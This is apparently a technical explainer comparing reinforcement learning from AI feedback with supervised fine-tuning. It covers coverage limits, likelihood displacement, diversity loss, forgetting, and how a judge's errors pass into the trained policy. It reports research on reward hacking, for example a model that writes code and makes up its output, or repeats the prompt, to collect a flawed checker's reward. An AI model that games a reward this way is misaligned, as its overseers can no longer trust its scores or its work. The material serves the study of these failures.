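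Reinforcement learning from AI feedback can reinforce a good answer only if the model samples it. With 64 samples per prompt, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears on about 6% of prompts. With four samples, it appears on about 0.4%. An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear on only about one prompt in 16,000, even with 64 samples, so its probability is effectively zero. SFT avoids this problem because the teacher supplies the answer and the loss directly raises its probability.

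The formula treats every answer separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. This is how Geng and colleagues' model, trained on pairs of answers with two and three headings, came to write answers with 81. Shared parameters can therefore help a policy move beyond the answers in its training data, but the judge has not evaluated these new answers.

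### A bandit with 100 answers

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the coverage problem with a bandit, a learning problem in which the model makes one choice and receives a reward. Their bandit has 100 actions ranked by true reward. The teacher's choices centre on about the 80th percentile, and the student's on about the 40th.

For SFT, they drew 500,000 actions from the teacher and fitted a policy to them. For RLAIF, they drew 500,000 pairs from the student, labelled each pair using the true reward, and fitted a reward function to the labels. They calculated the optimal policy for that function from the formula above, with $\beta = 0.1$. RLAIF improved on the student, but the SFT policy had a clearly higher average reward, even though its choices varied more. RLAIF fell short because the student's pairs contained no actions good enough to match the teacher's.

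Even when the labels are correct, the fitted reward function is reliable only for actions like those in the pairs. A smaller $\beta$ would in principle push the policy further towards the best actions, but it would also make the policy rely more heavily on the reward function, whose errors it may then exploit. Sharma and colleagues add that RLAIF could beat SFT in the bandit if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile.

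The bandit explains only part of their results with language models. Poor coverage is a good explanation for why SFT on GPT-4's answers did at least as well as feedback when no pair contained a GPT-4 answer. But it can't explain why feedback still added little when every pair contained one. The near-equivalence between SFT and DPO on such pairs explains that better.

### How much depends on the base model

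Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other base models did. Its own answers might have been too poor to learn from, or the model might have had little capacity to improve in this way. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on GPT-3.5's answers, then trained each on the other's preference data. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Model trained with DPO | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
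|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Mistral led by 23.5 points on either set of pairs. Both models did 2.6 points better with Mistral's answers, only slightly more than the standard error of such a difference. Poor answers in the pairs were therefore not the main reason for Llama's weak result. If they had been, Mistral's answers should have helped it much more.

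The swap doesn't show the main reason. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations, formed in pre-training, limit how much it can learn from preferences, and that this may be why feedback adds so little to SFT on GPT-4's answers. But the table reports final win rates, not improvements, and a stronger base model would probably lead after any reasonable training. The table also covers just two models of the same size. If the researchers built these pairs as they did in the main experiments, each pair also contained an answer from GPT-3.5, which the swap left unchanged.

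The experiment also used fixed pairs throughout. It therefore can't show whether Llama would have improved more by sampling new answers as it learned.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Poor coverage and a weak base model limit how far a policy can improve, but they don't explain how correct feedback could make it worse. With DPO, this can happen partly because the loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from 40% to 10% and the rejected answer's falls from 20% to 1%. The preferred answer goes from twice to ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62 at $\beta = 0.1$. But the total probability of all other answers rises from 40% to 89%, and the pair provides no information about whether those answers are any good.

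In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They produced it by training a model on just one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

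The cause lies in how a language model chooses words. It computes a vector from the text so far and compares this vector with one for each word in its vocabulary. Razin and colleagues show that, when training begins to favour one word over another, the log-probability of any third word $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-} \rangle$$

up to a constant shared by all third words. Here $W_z$ is the vector for that word, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the vectors for the preferred and rejected words. If the preferred and rejected words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. To take invented numbers, let "No" be $(1, 0)$, "Never" $(1, 1)$ and "Yes" $(-1, -1)$. The difference between the first two is $(0, -1)$. The negative meaning, represented by the first coordinate, has cancelled out, and the remaining direction favours "Yes".

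Training a model to prefer one kind of full answer can also make it give that kind less often. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each request, had a judge model identify refusals, and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusing to complying. On the training requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on held-out requests.

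Both policies were therefore much worse than their starting checkpoints at what the training was meant to improve. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. A reward model had chosen between such answers, but choosing at random had much the same effect, so wrong labels were not the main cause.

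To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues devised a score for how similar two answers are in the model's internal representations. On UltraFeedback, training on subsets of pairs with higher scores always lowered the preferred answers' probability more. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less.

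Displacement is often harmless, as when probability moves from one good answer to another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has a good record in general instruction following. The risk is greatest when both answers in a pair are better than what would replace them. This may have happened with Geng and colleagues' pairs, which came from two strong Qwen models.

### Less varied answers

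Training on a correct reward can also make a policy's answers less varied. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives only the answer or answers with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself, not only to a lack of exploration.

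With the penalty, the formula for the optimum gives the relative probability of any two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers are equally good, training preserves whatever imbalance existed between them. If a checkpoint writes one correct proof nine times as often as another correct proof, it will still do so after training. When the KL penalty weight $\beta$ is small, even a trivial difference in reward can shift the odds substantially. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) concludes that common settings, including a weak penalty and equal rewards, tend to make a narrow range of answers optimal.

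*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal policy, which would give no wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. Training then favours whichever imperfect policy has the highest score, meaning its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the checkpoint. Suppose one policy gives varied answers, is correct 95% of the time and has a divergence of 0.7. Another always repeats one correct answer that the checkpoint gave 1% of the time, so its divergence is 4.6. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the varied policy scores 0.88 and the repetitive one 0.54. At $\beta = 0.01$, the repetitive policy scores higher, at 0.954 compared with 0.943.

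Experiments confirm that RL often makes a model's outputs less varied. For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO on human preferences. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The PPO policy's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though they contradicted one another about as often as the SFT summaries did. GPT-4, used as the evaluator, still judged the PPO policy's summaries better on average, both for Reddit posts and for news articles unlike its training data.

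When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, both performance and variety fell, although the formula implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more of the checkpoint's variety. The theory of the optimum therefore doesn't fully predict what PPO does in practice. They also found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models from *AlpacaFarm*, perhaps because their measures work best on short texts.

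Preference training may not cause most of the loss of diversity, according to later work. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 7B models through each stage of their training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the pre-trained model's diversity set to 100%.

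| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL directly on the pre-trained model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO or RL in both full pipelines. The Think model learned to imitate the reasoning of only two teachers, whereas the Instruct model's SFT data came from a wider range of sources. Instruct kept more variety than Think after SFT, even though it started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and then lost more during DPO. The stage at which variety is lost therefore seems to depend heavily on the training data.

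RL without SFT preserved nearly all the variety, although it used no KL penalty, so the collapse that theory predicts at the optimum need not happen within an ordinary training run. The models trained this way also improved much less than the Think model. They solved 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pre-trained model and 93% for the Think model.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, a test of instruction following. In creative writing, the post-trained models won more than 97% of comparisons with the pre-trained model, but their stories were much more alike.

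Whether a loss of variety in a model's answers counts as a fall in quality depends on how people use the model. The loss barely affects a win rate based on one answer per prompt, but it matters more when a user samples many answers and keeps the best. A policy that always solves half of its problems and never solves the others gains nothing from ten attempts, whereas one that solves each problem 30% of the time will solve about 97% of them within ten. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often raises single-attempt accuracy while lowering success over many attempts.

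### Why reinforcement learning can still do better

Despite these problems, reinforcement learning often works better than a simpler loss that trains the policy directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) explains why, after first making the strongest case it can that reinforcement learning is an unnecessary detour. The paper compares two ways of learning from the same fixed set of preferences. The offline method applies DPO directly to the preferences. The online method fits a reward model to them, then trains the policy on new samples that the reward model scores.

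The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and neither can the policy's own samples. Under ideal conditions, the two methods also have the same optima. To see why, take any reward function $r$ and its best policy $\pi_r$, with $\beta$ at 1. From the formula for the optimum,

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$$

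The left side is the gap that enters the DPO loss, and the right side is the gap that enters the reward model's loss. The two losses are therefore equal, so the reward function that best explains the preferences corresponds to the policy that best explains them. The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the policy and the reward model can represent equivalent functions. It holds regardless of how well the preference data cover the possible answers.

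In practice, the online method did better. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the results with human summaries. They used the DPO loss in both methods to keep the comparison fair. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

| Training | Win rate, Pythia 1.4B | Win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
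|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The number of updates doesn't explain the gap, because offline and online DPO took equally many from the SFT checkpoint. The researchers also found evidence against five other explanations, including that the new samples help in themselves and that the reward model generalises better. The explanation they could not rule out is that judging a summary is easier than writing one (a generation-verification gap). A simple function may be enough to recognise good summaries, and a network can learn such a function from less data. If so, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all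 policies.

Several results support this idea. When reward models chose the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. If the idea is right, the online advantage should also vanish when writing is no harder than judging. With two-word summaries, the online stage raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary that the model could not see. A judge would need to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online stage brought no gain in this test, with scores of 0.354 before and 0.352 after.

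The support is not conclusive. The two special tasks differ from ordinary summarisation in other ways, and both tests used the small 1.4B model. The results also cover only online and offline learning from the same preferences, not imitation of a strong teacher, whose answers contain information the preferences lack.

The case for online learning may be stronger for AI feedback than the theorem implies. The proof treats the preferences as a fixed dataset, but in RLAIF the judge is available during training. If it scores each new answer directly, or regularly relabels answers for the reward model, the new samples add information. An accurate judge can then reward a good answer the first time the policy writes one.

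How much this helps depends on whether a language model judges answers better than it writes them. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models are often better at generating answers than at tasks like picking the better of two. This is compatible with the findings on summaries, since a good judge may be easy to train even when an untrained one is unreliable. But people choosing between a model's answers and its verdicts shouldn't assume that it judges better than it writes.

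### Forgetting

A comparison on the trained task alone can also miss an advantage of reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how much of its existing ability a model loses as it learns something new. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. The GRPO runs used a simple check of success as the reward and had no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming.

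Dozens of training runs with different settings made it possible to compare RL and SFT models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. It explained 96% of the variation across both methods in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

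Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. If a checkpoint solves a problem 20% of the time, it can become always correct by dropping its wrong answers, which gives a divergence of 1.6 from the original checkpoint. If SFT instead trains it to always give one particular answer that it would have written once in a million attempts, the divergence is 13.8. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the closest policy that is always correct. The proof measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the small experiment both directions predicted it nearly equally well.

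To find out which feature of reinforcement learning helped preserve earlier abilities, they compared four methods on the science questions. One sampled answers from the current policy and applied SFT to the correct ones. It retained earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, even though it never penalised wrong answers. SimPO, a relative of DPO that they trained on fixed pairs, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. The advantage therefore came from learning on the policy's own current answers, not from negative feedback.

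Most of Sharma and colleagues' experiments used DPO on a fixed dataset, which would not necessarily have this advantage. AlpacaEval would also have missed much of any forgetting. In the later experiments with Tülu and Olmo 3 checkpoints, further SFT lowered benchmark scores, as this account would predict, but DPO on fixed pairs often raised them. DPO, unlike SimPO, penalises distance from the starting checkpoint, which may be part of the reason.

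The evidence on forgetting is mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues find that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often comes with a loss of earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models of only one size, and a success check gives a much cleaner signal than most AI judges do.

SFT can also avoid forgetting if its answers are well chosen. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the original model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched reinforcement learning. Even excellent answers from a teacher could therefore cause forgetting if they are far from anything the model would write. On-policy distillation tries to avoid this problem by having the teacher correct the model's own attempts.

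## How errors pass from the judge to the trained model

Training can average out a judge's mistakes, copy them or amplify them. The outcome depends more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce than on how often the judge makes them.

### One wrong verdict, link by link

For the earlier prompt about the Moon's phases, the judge might prefer a wrong answer that attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow and ends with "as astronomers have long known" to the correct answer. This may be a one-off error, in which case the judge would probably choose correctly on a second try. Or the judge may tend to favour answers that appeal to experts.

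Sampling several verdicts from the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, averages out random errors. It doesn't remove a systematic bias, because the judge repeats that bias every time. Lee and colleagues could cancel one such bias, a preference for answers in a particular position, only because they knew about it and could swap the order of the answers.

When the judge's verdict is turned into a preference label, any error in the verdict is copied into the label. The label records which answer won but not why, so it is impossible to tell from a single label whether the judge chose that answer out of habit or for a sound reason.

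The reward model then fits one function to many labels. If its score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. Random labeling errors have no feature in common, so they mostly cancel out, though they shrink the differences between scores. Suppose one kind of answer should win 90% of the time against another. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, it wins only 82% of the time in the data. The better kind still scores higher, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52.

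A bias in the judge survives reward model training because it pushes many labels in the same direction. If the judge picks the answer with an appeal to experts in 70% of otherwise equal pairs, the reward model learns to add $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, to the score of any answer with such an appeal. It adds this bonus even on prompts where the judge made no mistake.

The policy update turns the judge's moderate preference for appeals to experts into an extreme one in the policy. Under the KL penalty, a bonus of 0.85 multiplies the odds of such an appeal by $\exp(0.85/\beta)$ in the optimal policy, or about 4,800 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If one answer in 1,000 appealed to experts before training, 83% would at the optimum.

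Strong optimisation also moves the policy towards answers that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A reward model trained only on answers with one appeal to experts might add 0.85 for each further one, so that five add 4.24 points. Fresh labels from the judge can correct this extrapolation, since the judge may well rate an answer with five appeals poorly, but they can't correct the judge's original preference for one appeal.

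If the judge scores answers directly, no preference labels or reward model can distort its verdicts, but the judge itself has to score unfamiliar answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a judge that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. This evidence compares different models and does not follow one policy through training, but a judge could similarly reject a smaller share of a policy's wrong answers as the policy improves.

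### Random errors mostly slow learning

The simplest case is a judge that accepts or rejects each answer. Let $p$ be its false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and $n$ its false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. Assume that these chances are the same for all wrong answers and for all correct ones. If the true reward $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward from the judge is

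$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] = p + (1 - p - n)\, r^*(y)$$

If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers ($p = 0.2$) and rejects 10% of correct ones ($n = 0.1$), a wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.2 and a correct one 0.9. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. The 0.2 common to both cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average reward. Each update still points in the right direction on average, but with 70% of the strength, so training takes about 1.4 times as many steps.

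Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case for GRPO without a KL penalty. If $p + n$ is below 1, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect judge. If $p + n$ equals 1, the verdicts contain no information about correctness and the policy learns nothing. If $p + n$ is above 1, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones and come to dominate the policy's output.

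Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the slowdown depends on the prompt. When the policy is right half the time, the errors in this example hardly change the standard deviation, and learning is about 70% as fast as it would be without them. When the policy is right only 10% of the time, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.44. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers then falls by more than half, from 3.33 to 1.58.

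With a KL penalty, random errors also lower the final result, and more training doesn't make up the difference. Multiplying the reward by 0.7 has the same effect on the optimum as raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.71. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that starts at 20% correct would reach 65% with a perfect judge but 50% with this judge. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO*: if $p + n$ is below 1, random errors lower the success rate at which training settles, but the rate stays above the starting checkpoint's.

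Experiments with random errors broadly agree with the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model to write Python programs and found that its accuracy rose when $p + n$ was below 1 and fell when $p + n$ was above 1. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed all the rewards on a random 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of questions, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

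The tolerance has limits that the formula doesn't capture. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong. Rad and colleagues compared two mixes of errors with the same value of $1 - p - n$, 0.3, and the policy did worse when most of the errors were false positives. Random errors lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi suspect that part of this loss came from training without clipping, since restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

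One language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's review wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $1 - p - n$ is 0.50. If these errors were random, they would only make training take about twice as long. But the review also describes judges that accept answers consisting of a single colon, or of a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. These errors depend on the answer's content, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

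### A faulty judge in the graded example

The earlier example with answers graded from 1 to 5 shows how much this matters. The starting checkpoint gave grade 1 answers 40% of the time, and its mean grade was 1.90. Suppose the judge grades everything correctly except one kind of grade 1 answer, which it gives a 6. These answers make up 1% of the checkpoint's output, and the other grade 1 answers make up 39%. The table shows the best policy under the same objective as before.

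| Policy | True mean, correct judge | True mean, faulty judge | Mean according to the faulty judge | Share of overrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 2.34 | 2.26 | 2.59 | 7% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 2.81 | 2.30 | 3.70 | 28% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.49 | 1.33 | 5.66 | 87% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 3.93 | 1.01 | 6.00 | More than 99% |

As the KL penalty weakens, the policy trained with the faulty judge improves a little at first, but once $\beta$ drops below about 0.7 it is worse than the starting checkpoint. The judge's own scores rise throughout, so they don't reveal the problem. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy is below the checkpoint and far below the teacher's mean of 3.90.

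The judge grades 99% of the checkpoint's answers correctly, so it would look excellent in a test on those answers. At $\beta = 0.5$, it grades only 13% of the trained policy's answers correctly, even though the judge hasn't changed.

Random errors at the same rate would have done almost no harm. If the judge gave a 6 to a random 1% of answers, an answer of grade $g$ would score $0.99g + 0.06$ on average. The best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would then have a mean grade of 3.48, compared with 3.49 for a perfect judge.

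These figures describe the optimum, which a training run may not reach. Coverage also limits which of the judge's errors the policy can exploit, but overrated answers are easy to find when they make up 1% of samples. With 64 samples per prompt, at least one would appear on 47% of prompts.

### Rewarding a keyword

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and patterned errors by adding known errors to a perfect checker. The task was arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers to each problem. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on new problems.

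| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Random false positives or false negatives, at a rate of 20% or 50% | 82.2% to 85.3% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

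The model started at 20.6%, so rewarding "python" left it far worse than no training would have. The other two patterns of false positives stopped its progress early. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, so it has little to learn from once nearly every answer earns a reward. With the checker that accepted approximate answers, the model reached that point by about step 50.

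The two keywords had such different effects because the model used them in different kinds of answers. When rewarded for "Certainly", it started its answer with the word and then did the arithmetic mostly correctly. When rewarded for "python", it wrote a program and made up the output. Training reinforced the whole answer, including the invented number.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, according to the perfect checker, of answers that contain the rewarded phrase. It is positive if these answers tend to be better than the others and negative if they tend to be worse. They trained 51 copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a different three-word phrase that always earned a reward. Four of these models illustrate the pattern.

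| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with good answers spread and led to a plateau. A phrase associated with bad answers led to collapse if it was common at the start. If it was rarer, the model usually learned to solve the problems before the phrase could spread. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

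The checker also has to make the error reliably before a model will exploit it. When the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training worked nearly as well as with a perfect checker. One likely reason is that correct arithmetic eventually earns more reward than a keyword that works half the time. But Qwen solved only about a fifth of the problems at the start, when the keyword would still have earned more. The result may therefore also depend on how quickly a model learns the task. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, the Qwen run began to collapse and then partly recovered after about 100 steps.

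False negatives did much less damage, even at very high rates. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to do the arithmetic in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models still improved at arithmetic, though more slowly. If a checker wrongly rejects only some correct answers, the policy can still earn the reward, provided that it finds correct answers the checker accepts.

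These experiments used simple errors on a narrow task. The qualitative results also held for a 32B model, but they depended on the starting checkpoint. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the reward for the word did no harm.

Errors in real checkers don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some faulty programs, and found that these false positives persisted during training but did not become more common. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false positives raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on held-out tests. The errors followed a pattern, but the policy apparently couldn't easily turn it into a general strategy.

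A judge may also share the policy's misconceptions, and more training can't correct a mistake that both make. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The loss was gradual, unlike the collapse with "python".

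### Why average accuracy predicts little

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is still useful, but only as a rough guide to how training will turn out. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than its starting checkpoint, while judges with 92% or more improved it. However, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based checkers for mathematics were much more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed test. Egashira and colleagues cite the same work as finding that policies could exploit the model-based checkers more easily, which led to worse results after training.

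The pattern of a judge's errors also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it. Egashira and colleagues tested one checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low, and another that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction.

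Errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this by ranking the starting policy's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They assume that a faulty reward gives out the same scores as a correct one, but to different answers. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the answer that receives the score $u$. The mean quality of the best policy under the KL penalty is then

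$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives high scores far more weight than low ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, answers that score above 0.9 make up 63% of the trained policy's output, while those below 0.5 make up less than 1%.

Suppose one faulty judge ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order and the better half correctly, while another ranks the better half in reverse and the worse half correctly. Each puts 25% of random pairs in the wrong order, so both have an accuracy of 75%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first judge produces a policy with a mean quality of 0.90, almost the same as a perfect judge would. The second produces one with a mean quality of 0.60, not far above the starting policy's 0.50.

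The KL divergence from the starting policy is the same in all three cases, because it depends only on the scores. A limit on KL divergence therefore restricts useful and harmful changes alike. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that correctly ranks the top 10% of answers comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, even if it ranks the rest incorrectly.

AI judges tend to be least reliable where, under this theory, their accuracy matters most, because good answers are harder to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then compared the rubric scores with GPT-4.1's preferences. The scores matched those preferences in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors, but a tie also gives the policy no guidance.

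Training on these rubrics did not reliably beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and, separately, with SFT on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had GPT-4.1 compare each model with the stronger Qwen3-8B. The rubric-trained model won 31.3% of comparisons on one set of general prompts and 21.7% on health questions, while the SFT model won 35.9% and 25.8%. The rubric-trained model did clearly better only on finance, where it won 37.2% and the SFT model won 26.0%.

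### A perfect ranking can still teach slowly

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy poorly if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among answers the policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that gives three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can be as accurate as one that gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. However, the first provides a much weaker signal.

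"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training. For a simplified policy, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

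Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, using a strong reward model in place of the true reward. They trained several weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its rankings but compressed its scores. All the rewards had the same overall scale, so the differences in variance came from how well each one separated this policy's answers.

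| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate by design, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlations are partly due to including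 the compressed reward.

High variance is useful only if the scores are reasonably accurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but these did not carry over to the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the first experiment's results better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer runs, the true reward stopped improving sooner with the less accurate reward models, and sometimes fell.

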